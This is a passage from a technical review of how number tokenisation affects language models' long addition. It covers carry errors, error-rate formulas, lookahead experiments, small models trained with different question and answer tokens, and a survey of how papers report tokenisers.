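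However, the comparison between the two groups is weak evidence. Google developed all three single-digit models, while OpenAI and Anthropic developed the three-digit models. The companies' training methods and data could explain the difference.

The cycle of three is stronger evidence that tokenisation affects addition, because it appears within a single model. GPT-5's training and size are the same for a 41-digit and a 42-digit sum, and the longer sum should be slightly harder. However, this evidence concerns only the mixture of token lengths, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would add better with single-digit tokens.

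### Are close carry errors independent?

Bie and colleagues tested whether close carry errors behave like independent accidents. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, regardless of what happened earlier in the sum, and makes no other errors. In a problem with *n* close carries, the probability of a correct answer is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, a sum with 4 close carries comes out right 92% of the time (0.98 to the power 4). With 10 close carries this falls to 82%, and with 20 to 67%. These are typical numbers of close carries for addends of 20, 50 and 100 digits. Even a small error rate per close carry makes accuracy fall steadily with length, without the rate itself having to rise.

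The formula also predicts where the first error occurs. The model must get the first *i* close carries right and the next one wrong, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*i* × *p*. If *p* is 5%, the first error falls on the first close carry in 5% of problems and on the fifteenth in 2.4%.

To check this, the researchers selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits. For each model, they kept only the problems that it had either solved or failed because of a close carry error, and chose the value of *p* that matched its error rate. The positions of the first errors were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the last digits of an answer.

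*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) had earlier found similarly scattered errors in small models trained on addition. Errors on 100-digit sums were spread roughly evenly over all positions. More than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, excluding two training runs that had almost completely failed.

The formula is consistent with Singh and Strouse's finding that the number of carries did not predict GPT-3.5's errors. They counted all carries, most of which aren't close, and their short addends typically produced only one or two close carries.

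### A different formula for whole answers

The independent-error formula describes only close carries. Raju and Netrapalli (2026, *A Model of Errors in Transformers*) found that a formula of the same form, with the same error rate for every answer token, fitted whole-answer accuracy poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on addition and seven other repetitive tasks, and let the models write out their reasoning before answering.

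They propose that a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, is slightly inaccurate at every position. These inaccuracies add up over the length of the problem, and the model writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If *q* is 2, it simplifies to

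accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the number of digits. The table compares this formula, with *r* set to 0.001 as an illustration, with a constant error rate of 1.9% per digit. The two give the same accuracy at 40 digits.

| Digits | Accumulating noise (%) | Constant error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 83 |
| 20 | 92 | 68 |
| 40 | 46 | 46 |
| 80 | 14 | 22 |

If noise accumulates, accuracy stays close to 100% for short numbers and then drops quickly, whereas with a constant error rate it starts to fall as soon as the numbers get longer.

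The new formula fitted the addition results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Gemini 2.5 Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed procedure on lists of digits and avoided the word "addition" in the prompt, the formula fitted its results too. Switching methods could also help explain the uneven accuracy that Bie and colleagues observed, although their prompt asked for only the answer.

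### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that Llama 3 makes errors because it looks ahead only one column to the right when it writes a digit. This one-digit lookahead may also explain why borderline carries are difficult.

A model that looks only one digit ahead for carries would get the first digit of 147 + 293 = 440 right, because the tens add up to 13. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the ones carry, and the model would have to guess between 3 and 4.

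To test this, Baeumel and colleagues gave four models five sets of 100 sums of three-digit numbers. In two sets, the tens digits always added to 9. In the other three, the tens column alone determined the carry. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer was right.

| Model | Number tokens | Tens add up to 9, carry from units (%) | Tens add up to 9, no carry (%) | Other three sets (%) |
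|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Single-digit | 77 | 71 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Single-digit | 68 | 75 | 96–99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single-digit | 94 | 80 | 99–100 |
| Llama 3 8B | Three-digit | 100 | 100 | 99–100 |

The single-digit models made most of their errors where the proposal predicts. Llama 3 made no errors in these two sets, but it produces the whole three-digit answer as one token, so it has to determine all the digits at once.

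However, the results don't fit a strict one-digit limit. If a model had no information about the units, it would guess a carry equally often in both difficult sets, and its two accuracies would add up to about 100%, whatever its preference for carrying. For the three single-digit models, the sums range from 143% to 174%, so these models must have used the units to some extent.

Baeumel and colleagues also calculated that a model that looks only at the next column for a carry would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time on random problems. This assumes that all 19 possible column totals are equally likely, but 9 is the most common, occurring 10% of the time with random digits. Guessing whether there is a carry in those cases would give 95% accuracy overall. Gemma 2 9B reached 98.8%, higher than both estimates.

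Other evidence shows that the next column nevertheless has the most influence. When Mistral and Gemma 2 9B were about to write the hundreds digit, simple classifiers that read the models' internal values correctly identified the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, and the tens digit notably more often.

The researchers also replaced the activity of the neurons for the tens digit in Gemma 2 9B while it was solving sums without carries, such as 347 + 231 = 578. The new activity came from sums where the tens produce a carry, such as 347 + 482 = 829. The average probability of the correct hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of a digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. The neurons for the tens digit therefore pass carry information to the hundreds digit.

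### Does the weakness depend on the tokeniser?

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed the same weakness in six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version on the last digit of the first token.

| Type of sum | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No carries | 79 |
| Hundreds column produces a carry by itself | 67 |
| Hundreds column produces a carry only because of one from the tens | 48 |

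The weakness persisted with three-digit tokens and with a larger model. If it also causes GPT-5's and Claude's close carry errors, those errors should cluster at the last digits of tokens.

The two studies define difficult carries differently. Bie and colleagues include any incoming carry in a column's total, while Baeumel and colleagues add only the two digits. In random long numbers, just over half of the close carries come from columns whose digits add up to 9, where looking one digit ahead isn't enough. In the rest, the digits add up to 8 with an incoming carry or to 10 without one, and looking one digit ahead is enough. Counting errors separately in these two groups would show how much of the close carry problem comes from a short lookahead.

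Looking only a short way ahead is less accurate when adding more than two numbers, because carries can be larger than 1. With four addends, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave it uncertain. If models look ahead only one digit, their predicted accuracy on the first digit is 88% for four addends and 54% for eleven. Mistral and Gemma 2 were close to these predictions with few addends but fell below them with eight to ten.

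*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) suggests that long carry chains aren't difficult in themselves. It tested three versions of a model from different stages of post-training. These versions solved 96.8–100% of problems built around long carry chains but only 65.6–73.8% of those with misleading carry patterns. The long-chain problems were less varied than ordinary ones, which may have made them easier to recognise.

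### Tests published later in 2026

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the tasks from *Number Cookbook*. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over 44 combinations of task and number format. The tasks include comparison and digit counting as well as arithmetic.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
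| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 |

Accuracy still fell sharply on long numbers, but extended thinking almost eliminated the drop in Gemini 3. It also raised the average request from 293 tokens to 6,247 and slightly lowered accuracy on shorter numbers. The tokeniser was the same at both settings, so most of Gemini 3's difficulty with long numbers came from how it worked out the answer, not from an inability to read the digits.

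Ni found that Claude could compare longer decimals than the other models, while Gemini was best at counting digits. Ni attributes such differences to the tokenisers. The tokenisers may be the cause, but the models differ in many other ways. The averages don't show how well each model adds or which errors it makes, so we can't tell from them whether the cycle of three persists in GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6.

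*LLM Mental Math*, an informal comparison updated in June 2026, asked each model to multiply each of seven pairs of numbers five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, the newest models in these tests, got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. But the pairs were the same for every model and included well-known sequences such as 123,456,789, so the models may have seen some of the products in training. Nine digits is also far shorter than the lengths at which Bie and colleagues found most errors.

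Open models still struggled with long sums. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Qwen3-32B, which uses single-digit tokens, solved 26% of additions of two 35-digit numbers when asked for only the sum. A model that guessed the carry whenever a column's digits summed to 9 would solve at most about 17% of such problems, so if Qwen3 wrote no hidden reasoning, it must often have used digits more than one place ahead.

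Asking Qwen3-32B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 14%. Prompting it to add one column at a time, and to record the carry and the remaining digits after each step, raised accuracy to 39%. But the recorded carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if the model had always written the same carry. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded steps, so the model seems to have obtained most of its correct answers some other way.

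Single-digit tokens do not prevent a model from adding long numbers exactly. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the parameters of two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In all ten sessions, the modified model solved all 100 test problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was instead fine-tuned on the same practice material, its accuracy still fell as the numbers grew longer. The model could add exactly with its existing tokeniser and the digits written in the usual order, but neither its original training nor the fine-tuning had taught it to do so.

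## Whether the effect comes from reading or from writing numbers

A tokeniser normally splits the numbers in a question and its answer the same way, so most experiments have changed both at once. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (September 2026), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue that the answer's tokens matter more, because those tokens determine how much a model must compute in one step. They trained small models with one kind of number token in the question and another in the answer. How quickly and reliably the models learned depended mainly on the answer's tokens, but the accuracy of the best models suggests that the question's tokens matter too.

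### One large step or three small ones

Suppose a model has a token for every number up to 999. To solve 347 + 231 = 578, it reads four tokens (347, +, 231 and =) and writes one, 578. It has to work out all three digits before it writes anything. A model with single-digit tokens reads eight tokens and writes three. It has to work out only the 5 before it starts writing, and it can use the 5 when it works out the 7.

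Training differs in the same way. After each predicted token, the training software adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. A three-digit answer therefore leads to three corrections if each digit is a separate token, but only one if the whole number is a single token.

A random guess at a three-digit answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, whether the model picks one of 1,000 number tokens or three digits in a row. But single digits divide the problem into three easier predictions, each with a 1 in 10 chance. If the model writes 579 and only the last digit is wrong, training on single digits identifies that digit as the error. Training on whole-number tokens treats 579 as no closer to the right answer than 124.

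Training loss reflects partial knowledge even with whole-number tokens, because it depends on the probability the model gives the correct token. The researchers' conclusion that these tokens give no partial credit is true only of the written answer. Suppose a model has learned only that the answer starts with 5. Its total loss can fall from 6.9 to 4.6 whether it spreads its probability evenly over the 100 whole-number tokens from 500 to 599 or, using single digits, gives the first 5 all the probability and guesses the other two digits. But the whole-number model has to learn which 100 tokens belong together, since their labels don't show that they share a digit.

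### Four combinations of question and answer

To separate the effects of reading and writing numbers, the researchers trained models on three-digit addition with all four combinations of single-digit and whole-number tokens for the input and the answer. Each model had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and the same vocabulary of 1,003 entries, so the number tokens could change without changing the model. Only the answer's tokens counted towards the loss.

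The researchers wrote the numbers backwards, so the models never had to anticipate a carry. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. They trained 720 models, using 10 random starting points for each combination at each of 18 training settings.

Every number had three digits, with zeros added where necessary, and no answer was longer. So misaligned chunks and length mismatch can't explain any of the differences.

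The researchers compared training curves at one of the 18 settings. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly from every starting point, while models that wrote whole-number tokens learned less reliably and reached lower accuracy. The curves looked similar regardless of how the numbers in the question were split into tokens.

The researchers then selected the five most accurate versions of each combination and tested them on 500 new sums. The table shows the average share of correct answers and of correct digits in each place.

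| Question | Answer | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

Only the models with whole numbers on both sides do clearly worse. The second row is almost the same as the third, whereas it should have resembled the fourth if only the answer's tokens mattered.

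The curves include every starting point at one setting, while the table includes only the best results from all settings. For the two mixed combinations, those results came from a learning rate ten times as high as the one in the curves. Whole-number answers therefore seem to make training less reliable, but a model can still learn to add with them if the question contains single digits.

### Why whole numbers on both sides are hardest

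When the question and the answer both use whole-number tokens, the training data contain no separate digits, so the model has to learn from the sums alone how 347 and 348 are related. In the mixed combinations, the digits on one side provide clues about the whole-number tokens on the other, which could explain why both mixed combinations did so much better.

Fu and colleagues make a related point about their own models trained on such sums. No answer exceeds 999, so the training examples would be the same if numbers wrapped around to zero at 1,000 or at 1,111. The examples therefore do not favour a method based on decimal digits.

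The errors in the last row of the table fit this explanation. These models got the units digit wrong in 14.3% of sums, and nearly all their wrong answers had a wrong units digit. In column addition, the units digit is the easiest to compute because it never receives a carry. The models seem to have learned the approximate size of the answer better than its exact value. Similarly, Fu and colleagues' classifiers could not identify a number's last digit from its embedding when the model had been trained only on sums with one token per number.

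### Which digits are ready in advance

The researchers also examined what the models had computed before writing anything, by training simple classifiers to identify each digit of the answer from a model's internal values at the equals sign.

In models that wrote single digits, the classifiers could identify the units digit, which comes first when the digits are reversed, but did little better than chance on the other two. In models that wrote whole-number tokens, the classifiers could identify all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was less clear in models that also read whole-number tokens. This pattern did not depend on how the question was tokenized.

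These results support what *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* calls the minimal computation hypothesis, which is that a model computes only what it needs for the current token. The result for whole-number answers is expected, since a model about to write 578 must have computed all three digits. The result for single digits is more informative, because the models had apparently not calculated the tens and hundreds even though the question contained everything needed to do so. However, a classifier can also fail because the information is there in a form it can't read.

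### What changes in the normal digit order

When a model writes the hundreds first, it has to anticipate carries. Training still corrects only the current digit, but the model can't reliably get that digit right without information about the later ones. The researchers repeated the experiment in this order and selected the four best versions of each combination. The table gives their average accuracy and how often a linear classifier identified the later digits at the equals sign. A dash means the paper's comparison of the two digit orders gives no figure for that combination.

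| Question | Answer | Correct answers | Tens digit identified | Units digit identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 1.000 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Single digits | Whole number | 0.957 | – | – |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 0.899 | – | – |

Here, even among the best versions, both combinations that wrote the answer in single-digit tokens solved every test sum, while both that wrote it as a whole-number token made mistakes. This supports the researchers' claim better than the reversed-digit results do.

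The last row also shows roughly how much these averages can vary. If every number is a single token, reversing the digits only renames the tokens and leaves the task unchanged. Yet the average was 0.853 with reversed digits and 0.899 in the normal order. Differences of a few hundredths between combinations are therefore weak evidence.

In the reversed order, the classifiers had identified the tens digit only 11–12% of the time in models that wrote single digits. The increase to 29% and 69% shows that models compute some later digits in advance when the task requires it. Information about the carry alone accounts for part of the increase. By a rough estimate, a classifier given only whether the tens produced a carry could identify the tens digit correctly 19% of the time, because a carry makes low digits more likely.

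The question's tokens make a large difference here, even though both models write single digits. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's internal processing depends mainly on the answer's tokens. Perhaps a model that reads 347 and 231 as single tokens adds them in one operation, which would make the later digits available early.

The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the mismatch between what training corrects and what the task requires may also explain why larger models handle some carries badly. A model learns about later digits only as far as that helps it with the current digit, so it may never learn to look ahead reliably.

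### Would larger models have the same difficulty?

An earlier experiment suggests that long output tokens may be a problem mainly for small models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, trained GPT-2-style models on an artificial language with three letters and fixed grammatical rules, and measured how often the models wrote valid sequences. Grouping the letters in threes improved the results of a model with 85 million parameters but worsened those of a model with 2.4 million.

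Huang and colleagues then changed the input and the output separately. Models of every size did better when they read letters in groups of three, but predicting groups of three helped larger models and harmed smaller ones. They suggest that a more detailed prediction task gives a large model more to learn from but is too hard for a small one.

The addition models had 3.4 million parameters, close to the smaller of those two sizes, so their results may overstate the disadvantage of long output tokens. But the artificial language had only 27 possible groups of three letters and involved no arithmetic, so the model size at which the disadvantage disappears could be very different for numbers.

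Fu and colleagues also show that three-digit answer tokens aren't too hard in themselves. They trained models with about 300 million parameters to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit chunks. They used two training algorithms, with two random starting points for each, and all the models became almost perfect. On shorter sums with one token per number, success depended on the starting point. The shorter task has only about 500,000 different sums, and each appeared roughly 1,000 times in training, so the models could memorise the training examples more easily.

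A model can also write a number in one step without predicting it as an indivisible unit. Kreitner and colleagues describe FoNE, which represents a number as a single token made of sine and cosine waves, from which the software decodes each digit separately. Their own BitTokens do something similar with bits, and small models learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly with them. This suggests that predicting a number as an indivisible unit may be a bigger obstacle than writing it in one step. However, with BitTokens the model also reads the numbers in the question as bits, so their success doesn't isolate the effect of how it writes the answer.

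### How this fits with misaligned chunks

Misaligned chunks are another explanation for errors in addition. The table compares how well the two explanations account for earlier results.

| Result | Misaligned chunks | Length of the answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of plain-digit sums without a length mismatch and 8.25% with one | Explains it | Doesn't explain it, because the chunks follow the same rule in both groups |
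| Llama 3.1 improved from 36.5% to 70.2% when only the question's digits were regrouped | May explain part of it | Doesn't explain it, because the model's training was the same |
| Models trained from scratch did better with single digits than with aligned three-digit chunks | Doesn't explain it | Could explain it |
| Small models learned less reliably when they wrote whole-number tokens | Doesn't explain it | Explains it |
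| Pythia models already trained on text added about equally well with one, two or three digits per token | Consistent, because the tokens were aligned | Explains it only if earlier training removed the disadvantage |

Both explanations can be true because they mostly concern different comparisons. The length of the answer's tokens matters when one model writes single digits and another writes longer chunks, while alignment matters when the chunks have the same maximum length but different boundaries.

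Reading and writing numbers could even contribute to the same error. In GPT-3.5's length mismatch problems, the second token of the answer combines digits from two columns of chunks. The model must produce all three of that token's digits at once, including the difficult first one. With single-digit tokens, there would be no chunk boundaries to misalign, and the model would produce that digit in a separate step.

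In Singh and Strouse's experiments, adding commas only to the answer helped GPT-3.5 much less than rewriting the whole problem with commas, as alignment predicts. The tests on trained models therefore don't fit the stronger claim that only the answer's tokens matter.

The gain Zheng and colleagues got by regrouping only the question's digits also suggests that reading matters. Their result is compatible with the small-model experiment, because they tested how well a trained model uses what it has learned, while the small-model experiment tested how a model learns to add.

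*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* makes the narrower claim that the answer's tokens limit what a model must compute in each step, but that architecture, data and size also matter. Its evidence from large models is indirect. An earlier study by the same group found that large models with multi-digit tokens have separate internal pathways for the hundreds, tens and units, while those with single-digit tokens have only one. These models use the same tokeniser for questions and answers, so the study can't show whether the question tokens or the answer tokens caused the difference.

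A stronger test would be to train larger models on long sums with every combination of question and answer format, where each is split into single digits, left-to-right chunks or right-to-left chunks. This would show how much of the difference comes from token length and how much from alignment.

### Comparisons between published models

If number tokens affect what a model has to learn, a comparison of two models' arithmetic also compares their tokenisers. To find out how often researchers take this into account, the paper surveys work from 2024 and 2025 on mathematical and numerical reasoning. The survey covers 120 papers with words such as "math", "number" or "arithmetic" in their titles, after excluding those in which the splitting of numbers was unlikely to matter.

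| How the paper treats number tokens | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning it | 83 |
| Tests only one type of model, without giving a reason | 20 |
| Includes a model whose tokeniser is not public, so the type is unclear | 6 |

Even in the first row, not all 11 papers examine the effect. Three compare models with different schemes and discuss the difference, four deliberately test only one type, and two train their own models. The other two mention number tokens only as background.

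Readers can't judge the size of the tokeniser's effect if a paper doesn't report how its models split numbers. The survey doesn't show that the 83 papers reached wrong conclusions. Many of them probably test word problems with short numbers, where the tokeniser makes less difference.

The survey's two categories also leave out important differences. The multi-digit category includes both GPT-2, which splits numbers into irregular chunks, and Llama 3, which splits them into regular ones. A useful description would include the maximum chunk length, whether the splits are regular, and the direction of grouping.

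Models from the same developer can also split numbers differently. The survey lists DeepSeek-Math-7B as a single-digit model and DeepSeek-R1 as a multi-digit one. Microsoft's Phi-3 uses single digits, but Phi-4 uses multi-digit tokens again.

### Same tokens, different accuracy

Models that split numbers the same way can still differ greatly in how accurately they add. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff* compares two small models with single-digit tokens, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of correct additions, with 100 problems for each length.

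| Digits in each addend | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 65 |
| 2 | 98 | 48 |
| 3 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 76 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 |

The smaller model is far more accurate, so neither size nor the way numbers are split into tokens can explain the gap. The page attributes it to more arithmetic in Qwen's training, which is plausible but untested. SmolLM2 failed a third of the one-digit sums, so the question format may also have lowered its score.

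These figures come from a personal project page with some clear mistakes. For example, it lists Llama 3 as a single-digit model, and it says one tokeniser splits 12345 into 360 and 91, which can't be right because tokens have to reproduce the original digits.

In a more controlled example, Fu and colleagues trained two models with the same design and tokeniser on the same web text, except that for one model they replaced every number token with a random one. The replacements kept each token's overall frequency but removed its connection to the surrounding text. When they then trained both models on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the model that had seen the original numbers learned much faster.

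The amount of reasoning a model writes before its answer can also affect accuracy more than the tokeniser does. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models on calculations with up to 15 significant digits. The models included GPT-5, which splits numbers into three-digit chunks, and Gemini 2.5, which splits them into single digits. Nearly all the models did well on addition, but on multiplication and division, those that reasoned at length did better than those that didn't. Without long reasoning, no model scored above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits were right before the first error. The models that did better used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. They wrote out intermediate results, so they didn't have to work out the answer in a few steps, whatever the length of their number tokens.
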